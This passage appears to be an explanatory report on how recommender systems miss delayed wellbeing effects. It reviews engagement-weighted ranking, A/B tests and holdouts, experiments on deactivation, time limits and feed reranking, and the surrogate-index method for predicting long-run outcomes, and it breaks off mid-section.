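# Surrogate outcomes and long-horizon reinforcement learning for delayed wellbeing effects in recommender systems

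## Why recommender systems do not register effects that arrive late

A recommender system is software that selects and orders what a person sees online, such as the posts in a social media feed or the next video in an app. Companies change these systems all the time and judge most changes by what users do over the following days. Wellbeing here means how a person's life is going psychologically, as measured by mood, life satisfaction, attention, sleep or sense of control, and it can take weeks or months to change. Two families of methods are meant to account for slow outcomes in quick decisions. Surrogate methods predict a long-run outcome from early measurements, and reinforcement learning picks recommendations for their value over a long sequence. Most published uses of either aim to keep people on a service rather than to improve their wellbeing.

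Suppose a video app changes its ranking, and in the first week the average user watches 2 per cent more. The team gives the change to everyone. Over the next two months, one user in ten drifts into watching later at night and sleeps half an hour less, while the rest sleep as before. No single video is to blame or objectionable, so nobody presses "hide" or "report". *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an expert report on recommender design, lists lost sleep among the harms that using a product can cause even when every item on it is acceptable. The lost sleep does not appear in the company's metrics, partly because of how the app builds a feed and partly because of how its staff test changes.

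### From a pool of items to a feed

A large platform can have billions of items available to recommend. Moderation first removes those that break the rules. A rough selection step that uses little compute then picks candidates that might interest the user, a more careful model scores each one, and a final step reorders the list, for instance to avoid five posts in a row from the same source. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public explanation updated in June 2026, gives the size of the shortlist for short videos on Facebook as about 10 to 100 reels.

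The score starts from predictions of what the user will do. Meta lists, among others, how long the person is likely to watch a reel, whether they will finish it, whether they will move on to another one afterwards, and whether they will hide it. X, the social network that used to be Twitter, released the code of a new algorithm for its "For You" feed in January 2026, as the trade publication PPC Land reported, and an updated version in May. For each post, a model estimates the probability of fifteen actions, from liking and replying to muting the author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

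score = sum of (weight × probability of the action)

Suppose a like has a made-up weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. A post with a 10 per cent chance of a like, a 2 per cent chance of a reply and a 0.1 per cent chance of a report scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.20. A blander post, with a 12 per cent chance of a like, a 0.5 per cent chance of a reply and no realistic chance of a report, scores 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17 and ranks lower in the feed.

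The model learns to make these predictions from records of past recommendations, which show who the user was, what the system showed and what the user then did. Nearly all such records are complete within seconds or minutes. A user's sleep two months later does not fit this format, because it describes a person over a period of time and follows thousands of recommendations, so there is no obvious record to attach it to. None of X's fifteen actions is a delayed outcome of this kind. Meta describes its own list as partial, so it may predict some slower outcomes.

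Some platforms train on more than behaviour. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about single items ("Is this post worth your time?"). Few users ever see such a survey, so the platforms train a model to predict the answer and add that prediction to the score. One platform put the correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, which is weak. Jonathan Stray, one of the paper's co-authors, explains in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that a platform that records a click still does not know what the person's experience was after reading the article. A survey answer is better evidence of that experience, but it covers only one item, and the tired user in the invented case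 might honestly rate every video as worth the time.

### What an experiment compares

People choose the weights in the score and decide on changes by experiment, so they could still account for a slow effect at that stage even if the score omits it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four meanings of a platform's "objective": the terms in the score; the metrics used to decide whether to launch a change, usually after one or two weeks; a team's goals over six to twelve months; and the company's headline figures, such as revenue or the number of daily users.

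Companies use randomised experiments, which the industry calls A/B tests, to decide whether to launch a change. Each user in the video app has two possible outcomes: how long they would sleep two months from now under the new ranking, and how long under the old one. The treatment effect for that user is the first minus the second. Someone who would sleep 6 hours 50 minutes under the new ranking and 7 hours 20 minutes under the old one has a treatment effect of −30 minutes. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. But if users are assigned to the rankings at random, the two groups are alike on average beforehand, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average treatment effect. In the invented case that effect is −3 minutes, since one user in ten loses 30 minutes of sleep. The long-run effect is the same difference, with outcomes measured months after the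 change.

Three minutes of sleep is hard to compare with a fifth of a point on a life-satisfaction scale, so researchers divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people differ on the outcome. If nightly sleep among the app's users has an SD of 60 minutes, a three-minute effect is 0.05 SD. By the usual sample-size calculation, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small, with sleep measured for every one of them. The size is realistic, since Cunningham and colleagues put the effects of ranking changes on broad outcomes such as wellbeing typically below 0.05 SD. They also warn that an average can conceal a concentrated effect. What looks like a 1 per cent change for everyone can be a 10 per cent change for a tenth of users, just as the video app's three-minute average conceals the half hours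 of sleep that some users lose.

Measuring a long-run effect means keeping some people on the old version for a long time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice, based on a workshop with staff of 15 platforms. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, which is at least 27 new ones on an average day. Experiments typically last between three days and three months. Most run for two weeks or less, according to a count across 13 organisations by Gupta and colleagues, which the workshop paper cites. However, at least seven platforms have tested a single feature for three months or more, and Facebook ran a test on notifications for over a year.

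Many platforms also measure long-run effects with a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who do not receive a particular change, or any of a year's changes. Twitter began one in 2016 by leaving some users on a chronological feed. When a holdout excludes a whole year's changes, it is hard to trace a harm to any one of them, because the difference between the groups reflects their combined effect. Holdouts are also easy to run badly. Moehring and colleagues point out that if engineers stop retraining the models behind the holdout's feed, those users get an artificially poor service and the new version looks better than it is.

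Long tests remain rare because it takes a year to learn what keeps someone on a platform for a year, and because a change whose benefits arrive slowly may look like a failure in the first weeks. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for over four years, told Hendrix how hard it is to convince colleagues that something bad for their current metrics will turn out well in two years.

A two-week experiment on the video app would end before most of the sleep loss had built up. Even a twelve-month holdout would miss it if the analysts compared only minutes watched and days active, so they would also need to ask users about their sleep.

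### Engagement, retention and wellbeing

Discussions of what platforms "optimise for" often merge engagement, retention and wellbeing. Engagement is what a user does with an item, such as a click, a like or a minute of watching. Retention is whether and how often the user comes back to the service. Wellbeing is how the user's life is going, on some stated measure. The three can move together, and often there is no reason to expect otherwise. Stray says in the same interview that someone who returns to a product over months or years is probably getting something out of it.

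Short-term and long-term effects on engagement can also go in opposite directions. Sigerson and colleagues report that Microsoft's search engine Bing once deliberately made results less relevant for some users. Those users put more effort into rewording their searches, which looks like higher engagement on a simple count of activity, but they gradually lost confidence in the service and came back less often. In a Facebook experiment, the company removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, mainly terms that demoted clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month, those users were more active on most measures and viewed about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. The workshop participants thought such reversals were uncommon.

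There is less direct evidence on the relationship between engagement and wellbeing. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. A feed can therefore get more reactions by showing posts that leave users with unpleasant feelings. However, these feelings were responses to particular posts, which is far from a measure of users' mood or sleep months later.

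Retention and wellbeing are the hardest pair to separate, because coming back looks like approval. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how the two can diverge by assuming that people have inconsistent preferences. In the paper's example, a guest at a party empties a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest would like more, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl.

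In their model a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's judgement counts as what the user really wants. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. Once inside, it gains something from each item until it has had enough. But whenever an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Four quantities describe the situation: the average value *v* of an item while interest lasts; the value *W* of whatever else the person could be doing in that time; the chance *q*, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more; and the chance *p* that an item triggers the impulse to continue, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". On average, then:

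session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session that the user wanted, and the second the part that runs on afterwards. Putting in *v* = 2 and *W* = 1 gives the following:

| Content | Items wanted | Items watched on impulse afterwards | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.9, p = 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
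| q = 0.9, p = 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| q = 0.9, p = 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| q = 0.9, p = 10/11 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| q = 0.95, p = 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The last two rows have the same session length, but the user is better off only in the one where the content holds their considered interest for twice as long as in the top row. In the other, the content is only harder to put down, and the user gains nothing. A platform that records only session length cannot tell the two apart, even if its sole aim is to please its users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can vary, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero net benefit. Up to that point, retention looks healthy because the user keeps opening the app every day, despite regretting how long each visit lasts. If *p* rises slightly further, the user quits.

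In this model, users regret staying too long but never regret visiting. The model assumes that the reflective self decides whether to visit, that it accurately estimates what a visit will bring, and that past use does not change what it wants. Late effects make the accurate estimate less plausible. Someone who sleeps badly and does not connect it with the app will overestimate the value of a visit, and may keep returning after the harms outweigh the benefits. Daily use would then be even weaker evidence of benefit than the table suggests.

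### Two ways to bring the later outcome forward

In machine learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose what to recommend in each situation. X's policy is, roughly, to show the posts with the highest weighted scores. A reward is the number a learning system is built to maximize. Engineers choose what it measures, which can be likes, minutes watched, return visits the next week or, in principle, users' answers to a question about sleep.

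Surrogate methods mostly improve the forecast that people use to decide whether to launch a change, rather than altering the policy itself. Analysts take past users for whom they have both early signals and the late outcome, and learn to predict the outcome from the signals. For the video app, they might predict sleep at two months from the minutes of viewing after midnight in the first week. After testing a new ranking for a week, they compare the two groups' predicted sleep. The early measurements are called surrogates, and the prediction made from them and from what the company already knew about each user is called the surrogate index. The comparison is sound only if the new ranking affects sleep through the measured signals, and if the old relationship between those signals and sleep still holds. Analysts would miss the effect of a ranking that left people more agitated at bedtime without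 increasing their late viewing.

Reinforcement learning optimizes the recommendation policy by estimating the total reward that will follow if the system shows a video and then continues with its policy. An ordinary ranking model scores the video only by the reaction it is likely to get now. With reinforcement learning, a video that earns fewer minutes tonight can score higher if people who see videos like it return more often next week. To learn this, the system needs records of long sequences of recommendations and a way to credit a late reward to the earlier choices that contributed to it. Planning further ahead does not change what the reward counts. If the video app's reward is minutes watched over two months, a policy that moves viewing into the night and keeps it there can score higher than one that lets people go to bed, and the reward does not count the lost half hour of sleep.

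## What experiments have measured about platform use, feeds and wellbeing

Surrogate methods and reinforcement learning can account for wellbeing only if someone has measured it. The best evidence on how platforms affect wellbeing comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to leave a platform, ask them to use it less, or change what its feed shows them.

Leaving a platform, limiting time on it and changing its ranking have different effects on what a person sees. Someone who leaves the video app no longer sees its late-night videos, but also loses whatever they enjoyed there and probably opens another app instead. Someone with a daily time limit sees less of the same feed. Only changing the ranking tests the recommendations themselves, and researchers have done that far less often than the other two.

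### Leaving Facebook or Instagram

In the six weeks before the 2020 US election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran the two largest experiments on leaving a platform, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2026). The team included Meta staff, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) describe the design in detail in a working paper of the same title. The participants were 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The team offered a random 27 per cent $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. The experiments therefore measure the effect of five extra weeks off the platform. Paying the control group to leave for a week also meant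 that both groups knew the study was about leaving social media, which reduces the risk that only one group gives the answers it thinks the researchers want.

At the end, participants said how much of the time over the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious, and the team combined the three answers into an index. Staying off Facebook improved the index by 0.060 SD and staying off Instagram by 0.041 SD. Some people in the six-week group logged back in, so these figures are scaled up to show the effect of not using the platform at all. For Facebook, the payment removed about 87 per cent of normal use, so:

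effect of staying off = difference between the groups ÷ share of use removed ≈ 0.052 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 0.060 SD

An improvement of this size is hard to notice in one person. Averaged over the three questions and both platforms, it is equivalent to 3.8 per cent of people answering that they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The average psychological intervention, a category that includes cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness, improves wellbeing by 0.27 SD, according to a review that Allcott and colleagues cite. Leaving Facebook had 22 per cent of that effect and leaving Instagram 15 per cent. The Instagram result is also less certain, because it is statistically significant on its own but not after a correction for the 61 outcomes in the study, most of them political.

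The team tracked phone use for more than a quarter of the participants. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. People who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it on other apps, so their total phone use fell by only about nine minutes a day. The experiments therefore compare Facebook and Instagram with whatever people used instead, such as TikTok, YouTube or a web browser. If these substitutes affect mood in the same way, the experiments understate the platforms' effects. They also cannot separate the effect of the ranking from that of friends' posts, comments or advertisements.

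Leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 SD among women aged 18 to 24. In each of the other three age and sex groups, the estimate was less than half as large and not statistically distinguishable from zero. On Facebook, people aged 35 and over benefited more than younger adults. The team had not planned these comparisons in advance, and the difference among the four Instagram groups falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062), so the result for young women needs replication.

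Earlier trials were much smaller and their results varied widely. In two trials with about 150 people each, the estimated benefits of a week's break were 0.02 SD and 0.47 SD. Across seven earlier trials, the weighted average benefit was 0.11 SD, about twice the new estimates.

Allcott and colleagues also analysed their data as if there had been no experiment, comparing heavier users of the platforms with lighter ones and following the same people over time. The resulting estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign. A company that compared heavy and light users to learn how its product affects mood could make the same mistake, even with very large samples.

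### Limits that researchers set and limits that users choose

A platform or a parent is more likely to propose a daily limit than a six-week break. Researchers at Carleton University tested daily limits in four experiments, published in *Clinical Psychological Science* in 2026. The first three involved 644 iPhone users under 30, who spent nearly three hours a day on social media. Most of those in the limit groups were asked to stay under 30 minutes a day for three weeks. Each week, all participants sent in screenshots of their screen time and rated their wellbeing, including depression, anxiety, loneliness and emotions.

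The limits did not improve any of these ratings compared with normal use, but few people kept to them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*, only 10 per cent of the 346 people who had a limit and provided later data stayed under 30 minutes during even one week. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) puts the actual reduction at roughly 12 to 29 minutes a day, or 7 to 16 per cent of three hours. The fourth experiment raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders, but more than half of those with the limit still exceeded it on all 21 days.

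The experiments therefore show what happens when researchers tell young adults to cut down, which is useful to know before recommending it, but they provide little evidence about what would happen if people did cut down. They included fewer than 900 people in total, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as those in the deactivation experiments.

The Carleton team was trying to replicate a 2018 experiment by Melissa Hunt and colleagues, in which students limited three apps to ten minutes each a day. Those students became less lonely, and the ones who were most depressed at the start became less depressed. But Dolan points out that students in the early trials used social media for only about an hour a day before the limit. A 30-minute limit therefore cut their use by about half, compared with five-sixths for the Carleton participants.

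Limits that people choose for themselves seem to work better. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Some of them received an optional tool for setting daily limits on their own apps, and they were not paid to use it. In this group, 89 per cent set limits, and the group as a whole used the apps less than the control group throughout the experiment. Participants were also willing to pay to keep the tool, which is hard to explain unless they expected to use their phones more than they wanted to.

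Another treatment in the same experiment paid people to use the apps less for three weeks. They continued to use them less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly a habit and that using an app less now makes it easier to use it less later. Habit can also increase use, so a ranking that adds ten minutes a day this month may add more next month, even if the ranking does not change.

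Using an economic model fitted to these results, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31 per cent of participants' use, or 48 minutes a day. Kleinberg and colleagues' example of the party guest illustrates this kind of regretted use. The estimated excess was less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than an hour for 32 per cent. The estimate covers web browsers as well as social media apps, and it does not show how much of the excess is due to recommendations.

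During the experiment, participants less often reported losing sleep because of their phones, using them for longer than intended or having difficulty putting them down. They also reported a modest improvement in overall wellbeing. Questions about control seem a promising late outcome for a recommender system because they concern use of the product itself, whereas general mood depends on much else in a person's life. But people's answers may not change when their behaviour does. In *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, a trial of an app called Wellspent, participants spent about 29 fewer minutes a day on their most problematic app, but after two weeks they felt no more able to regulate their social media use than before.

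### Attention and sleep

Almost all of these results rely on self-reports from participants who knew which treatment they were getting. *Effects of limiting digital screen use on well-being, mood, and biomarkers*, a trial with adults, warns that this may exaggerate the benefits, because people who have cut down may report the improvement they think the researchers hope for. In HealthDay's *One week less on social media linked to better mental health*, Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, makes the same objection to a study of a one-week break from social media. Its participants had volunteered for the break and may have expected it to help.

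Attention and sleep are easier than wellbeing to measure without asking people how they feel. Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being*, used an app to block all internet access on participants' phones for two weeks, but participants could still call, text and use the internet on other devices. They became better at a computer task that requires sustained attention, and reported better mental health and higher wellbeing. Expectations are less likely to explain the improvement on the task than the improvement in survey answers, although people who expect to improve may try harder.

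According to the paper, 91 per cent of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes. That is only slightly more than the 87.5 per cent (1 − (1/2)³) expected by chance if each score were as likely to rise as to fall and the three were independent. The average differences between the groups are better evidence. Blocking the internet removes email, news, maps and games as well as social media, so the result cannot be attributed to feeds.

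British teenagers who took part in trial restrictions on social media in 2026 told interviewers that they went to bed earlier and felt more rested, according to the UK government's *Social media intervention research 2026* (2026). But *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem*, which tracked students' sleep with a motion-sensing watch, found that cutting back for two weeks had no significant effect on sleep or any other outcome. The two studies differ in age group, setting and kind of restriction, so their results do not contradict each other. The student trial's discussion section also raises the possibility that two weeks was too short.

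### Changing what the feed shows

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed the feeds of 9,386 Americans on Facebook, X and Reddit without the platforms' help. Participants installed a browser extension. When they opened one of the sites, it sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before anything appeared on the screen. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking, and everyone else got one of five alternatives:

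- one moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
- one did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content;
- one replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value;
- one replaced political posts with posts that challenge stereotypes about the two parties;
- one added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

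The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 election. The researchers measured wellbeing with the WHO-5, a questionnaire from the World Health Organization. It asks how often in the past two weeks a person has felt cheerful, calm and active, has woken up rested, and has found daily life interesting. For the five rankings together, the estimated effect was −0.003 SD with a standard error of 0.019. The standard error measures how far chance alone is likely to move an estimate, and a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two of them on either side:

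−0.003 ± 1.96 × 0.019 = −0.040 to 0.034 SD

The true average effect could therefore be zero, a small harm or a small benefit. The interval just excludes a benefit as large as the 0.041 SD estimated for leaving Instagram, although the two experiments used different questions. The estimates for individual rankings are less certain, with intervals extending about 0.055 SD either way, so any one of the five could have lowered wellbeing by 0.04 SD without the experiment detecting it.

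The new feeds did reduce hostility between supporters of the two parties, by 0.027 SD, and led people to spend slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X. An index of self-reported user experience fell by 0.038 SD, mainly because of the ranking that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues describe this as an increase in negative experiences. However, the index also includes two positive questions, about meaningful connections and learning something useful, so part of the fall may reflect fewer good experiences. The researchers suggest that the inserted posts may have displaced content people valued from accounts they follow.

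User experience got slightly worse, while the WHO-5 score did not detectably change. Stray and colleagues note that answers to questions about recent experiences on a platform change more readily under a new ranking than answers to broader questions do. This makes them attractive as early signals, but a change in them may not carry over to wellbeing.

The wellbeing result is weaker evidence about feeds in general than the size of the experiment suggests. Four of the rankings were meant to reduce political hostility and the fifth to inform people about the news, and none was meant to help people sleep or stop scrolling. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, where it recorded an average of about eight and a half minutes of active use a day across the three sites. Just over half of the participants said they spent more than an hour and a half a day on social media, so most of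 what they saw probably did not change.

The follow-up was also shorter than six months. The new rankings began between early September and late October, and the last survey took place in mid-January, three to four months later for most feeds. The estimate also includes answers to a survey just before the election, when some people had used their new feeds for only a few weeks. Stray and colleagues argue that their results should last because users finish adjusting to a new algorithm within about three months. The three-month figure comes from industry experience of how people respond to a platform, and mood or sleep may change more slowly.

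Responses fell from 16,823 in the first survey to 5,700 in the second and 3,739 in the last, or 22 per cent of the original number. Much of the early drop came from people who removed the extension within a week, and the researchers excluded them. Of those who stayed longer, 53 per cent answered at least one of the later surveys. Response rates were similar in all groups, so the comparison between them is probably fair. But if people who were doing badly dropped out of every group at the same rate, the result applies only to people who were doing better.

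Despite these limits, this experiment comes closest to providing the data that a method for delayed wellbeing would need. Researchers recorded 196 million items that participants saw in their feeds and asked the same people months later how they felt. However, a model trained on this data would have fewer than 4,000 answers about wellbeing to learn from for January.

### Little harm, or harm to a few

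Ferguson combined 27 experiments on social media use in a 2024 meta-analysis and concluded that the average effect on mental health was not distinguishable from zero. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed his work in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* and reached the opposite conclusion. They objected that he had not examined whether the effect depended on the intervention's length. If a benefit takes weeks to appear, averaging one-day breaks with month-long ones will make it look smaller than it is.

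Even an agreed average can hide a concentrated effect, as with the video app's lost sleep. Each row of this table contains invented effects that average 0.06 SD, the estimate for leaving Facebook:

| Who is affected | Effect on them | Effect on everyone else | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.06 SD | – | 0.06 SD |
| One person in ten | 0.60 SD | 0 | 0.06 SD |
| One person in five | 0.50 SD | −0.05 SD | 0.06 SD |

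In the second row, the affected tenth of users would gain more than twice as much from leaving as people gain from the average psychological intervention. In the last row, leaving helps a fifth of users considerably and makes the rest slightly worse off, so telling everyone to quit would be bad advice for most people.

Experiments estimate average effects rather than each person's own, so researchers have to guess which characteristic identifies vulnerable users and then compare groups. The results so far are mixed. The estimate for young women on Instagram supports the idea that harm is concentrated in some users. So does a study of young adults who took a one-week break from social media, in which people with problematic use improved most, according to Psychiatric Times' *Can Social Media Detox Affect Mental Health?* (2026). But Allcott and colleagues found that the effect of deactivation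 did not differ significantly between heavier and lighter users, or between people with better and worse initial emotional states. In the ranking experiment, the effect on WHO-5 scores did not differ significantly by party, race or sex.

These comparisons could still miss effects on a vulnerable minority. The heavier half of users includes many people who are content, and they dilute any effect on the others. The most dependent users may also never have joined the deactivation experiments, because participants had to be willing to give up the platform for $25 a week. Fewer than 1 per cent of those invited completed the study.

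The deactivation experiments also included only adults, whereas the strongest claims of harm concern teenagers. The World Happiness Report (2026) argues from seven lines of evidence, including surveys, company documents and natural experiments, that social media is not reasonably safe for children and adolescents. Some of this harm may be collective. Someone who quits Instagram alone may feel worse for missing out, because their friends still arrange their social lives there, but might not if their whole school class quit together. The trial planned in *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health* will therefore assign whole groups of young people who know each other to cut their screen use together.

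## How a surrogate index is built

The experiments on feeds and deactivation took weeks or months to produce any evidence about wellbeing, and a company that runs tens of thousands of tests a year cannot wait that long for each one. Medical researchers faced the same problem decades ago. Doctors prescribe blood pressure drugs to prevent strokes and heart disease, but a trial needs years to record enough strokes, so many trials measure blood pressure after a few months instead. Cancer trials often measure whether tumours shrink, because survival takes much longer to measure. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, define these surrogate endpoints as substitutes for directly measuring whether patients feel better, function better or live longer. They cite estimates that between 20 and 78 per cent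 of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

### What makes a measurement a valid substitute

It is tempting to accept any early measurement that correlates well with the late outcome, and some definitions in use in the 1980s asked for little more. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter criterion. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. For that to work, the surrogate has to predict the outcome, and it also has to capture everything the treatment does to the outcome:

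rate of the outcome, given the surrogate's history and the treatment = rate of the outcome, given the surrogate's history

In a blood pressure trial, this means two groups of patients with the same blood pressure readings must have the same rate of heart disease, whichever drug they took. If one drug also damages the heart in a way that doesn't act through blood pressure, the equation does not hold.

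Whether a measurement is a valid surrogate therefore depends on what is being compared. Prentice notes that blood pressure may be a valid surrogate for comparing two blood pressure drugs but is unlikely to be one for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, late-night viewing might be a good surrogate for sleep in a comparison of two autoplay settings on a video app, but a bad one in a comparison of feeds with different amounts of distressing news.

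The criterion is hard to meet even in a favourable case. Researchers wanted to judge breast-screening programmes by the number of advanced cancers rather than by deaths. The "advanced" category would have to be wide enough that cancers outside it carried almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that women in it faced the same risk whether or not they had attended screening. Widening the category makes the second condition harder to meet, because it adds milder cases and screening may well change the mix of mild and severe ones.

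Day and Duffy (1996), in *Trial Design Based on Surrogate End Points*, predicted mortality from several characteristics at diagnosis rather than from a single dividing line. They then compared predicted mortality between screening schedules, and calculated that a British trial could report ten years earlier this way. They still considered surrogates "clearly hazardous or even unacceptable" for questions of primary importance, and recommended them only for subsidiary ones.

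### Two datasets and a subtraction

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed this idea into a general method for combining many early measurements. It uses two datasets, each with a gap:

| | Treatment | Earlier characteristics | Surrogates | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded | Missing |
| Historical data | Missing | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded |

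For a platform, the experiment is last week's test of a new feed. The historical data might come from a panel of users who answered a wellbeing survey months after the platform logged their behaviour. Write *S* for a person's surrogates, *X* for their earlier characteristics, such as age and past use, and *Y* for the long-run outcome. The method then has four steps:

1. In the historical data, estimate the average outcome for people with each combination of surrogates and characteristics: μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]. This function is the surrogate index.
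2. Use it to predict the missing outcome of every person in the experiment.
3. Average the predictions in each group.
4. Subtract the control group's average from the treatment group's.

If the chance of getting the treatment depended on *X*, analysts need to weight the averages in step 3 to correct for that. They can estimate μ with any prediction method. When they use linear regression, the procedure reduces to multiplying the treatment's effect on each surrogate by that surrogate's coefficient and adding up the products.

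Suppose, with invented numbers, that the video app tests a feed change for seven days. It has two surrogates, a satisfaction score and the minutes a person spends on the app late at night, and it wants to predict the WHO-5 wellbeing score three months later. In the historical data, a satisfaction score 1 SD higher goes with a later WHO-5 score 0.30 SD higher, and each extra minute of late-night use goes with one 0.01 SD lower. Leaving *X* aside:

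| | Old feed | New feed | Difference | Predicted effect on WHO-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction score | 0 SD | 0.10 SD | +0.10 SD | 0.10 × 0.30 = +0.03 SD |
| Late-night use | 20 min | 24 min | +4 min | 4 × −0.01 = −0.04 SD |
| Surrogate index | −0.20 SD | −0.21 SD | −0.01 SD | 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01 SD |

A team that looked only at satisfaction would launch the change. If it looked at both measurements, it would have to decide whether a better survey score is worth four more minutes of late-night use. The index weights each measurement by its estimated association with later wellbeing, so the prediction depends on how accurate those coefficients are. If the true coefficient for late-night use were −0.005 SD per minute, the predicted effect would be 0.03 − 0.02 = +0.01 SD, and the change would look beneficial.

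The index also varies less from person to person than the outcome, so an experiment needs fewer people. If late-night use has an SD of 20 minutes and is unrelated to satisfaction, the index has an SD of √(0.30² + 0.20²) = 0.36, compared with 1 for the WHO-5 score. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 SD, an experiment would need about 157,000 people per group with actual WHO-5 scores, or about 20,000 with the index if the coefficients are exactly right.

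Day and Duffy found a similar gain, with a variance only a third as large as when actual deaths were used. Begg and Leung (2000), in *On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials*, agreed that the calculation was technically correct but rejected the strategy behind it, and blamed Prentice's criterion itself. It is odd that predicting deaths should give a more precise estimate than counting them. The extra precision comes from assuming that any variation in deaths the surrogates don't explain is unrelated to the treatment. If that assumption is wrong, the analysts have discarded the evidence that would have shown the error.

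### The three assumptions

*W* is 1 for people who got the new feed and 0 for the rest, and *P* is the dataset a person belongs to. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the vertical bar means "among people with the same".

**Unconfoundedness** requires that W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X in the experiment. Y(1) and S(1) are the outcome and surrogates a person would have under the new feed, and Y(0) and S(0) are those under the old one. Among people with the same X, the feed a person gets must be unrelated to the outcome and surrogates they would have under either feed. Random assignment guarantees this.

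**Surrogacy** requires that W ⊥ Y | S, X in the experiment. This is Prentice's criterion with earlier characteristics added. Among people with the same background, satisfaction and late-night use, knowing which feed they had must not help predict their later WHO-5 score.

**Comparability** (P ⊥ Y | S, X) means that people with the same surrogates and background must have the same distribution of later outcomes in both datasets. The historical data must also include people similar to each person in the experiment. Athey and colleagues note that earlier work on surrogates relied on comparability without stating it.

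Surrogacy fails if the feed affects long-term wellbeing in a way that bypasses the surrogates, such as by leaving people agitated at bedtime. Using more surrogates helps. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser that uses clicks to predict purchases. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked tended to buy, so the advertiser will predict too many purchases from a new clickbait advertisement. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website as a surrogate reduces the error, because people who clicked by mistake soon leave.

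A hidden common cause of the surrogate and the outcome is a problem even when the feed has no direct effect on wellbeing. Suppose unmeasured stress keeps some people up late on their phones and also lowers their wellbeing, and that two people each spend 40 minutes on the app at night, one with the new feed and one with the old. The new feed accounts for some of the first person's 40 minutes, so the second person, who reached 40 minutes without it, is more likely to be stressed. The feed a person had therefore predicts their later wellbeing, even among people with equal late-night use. Randomising the feed does not prevent this, because late-night use is not itself randomised.

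Stress would also distort the historical coefficient on late-night use, which would include harm that stress had caused. This is a serious worry for a platform because historical coefficients come from comparing people who use a product differently, and such comparisons proved unreliable in the deactivation data. In the worst case, a change can improve a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

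### What analysts can check

The two datasets alone cannot reveal whether surrogacy or comparability holds, because neither records both a person's feed and their later outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that the three assumptions together have no testable implications in such data. Testing them takes more:

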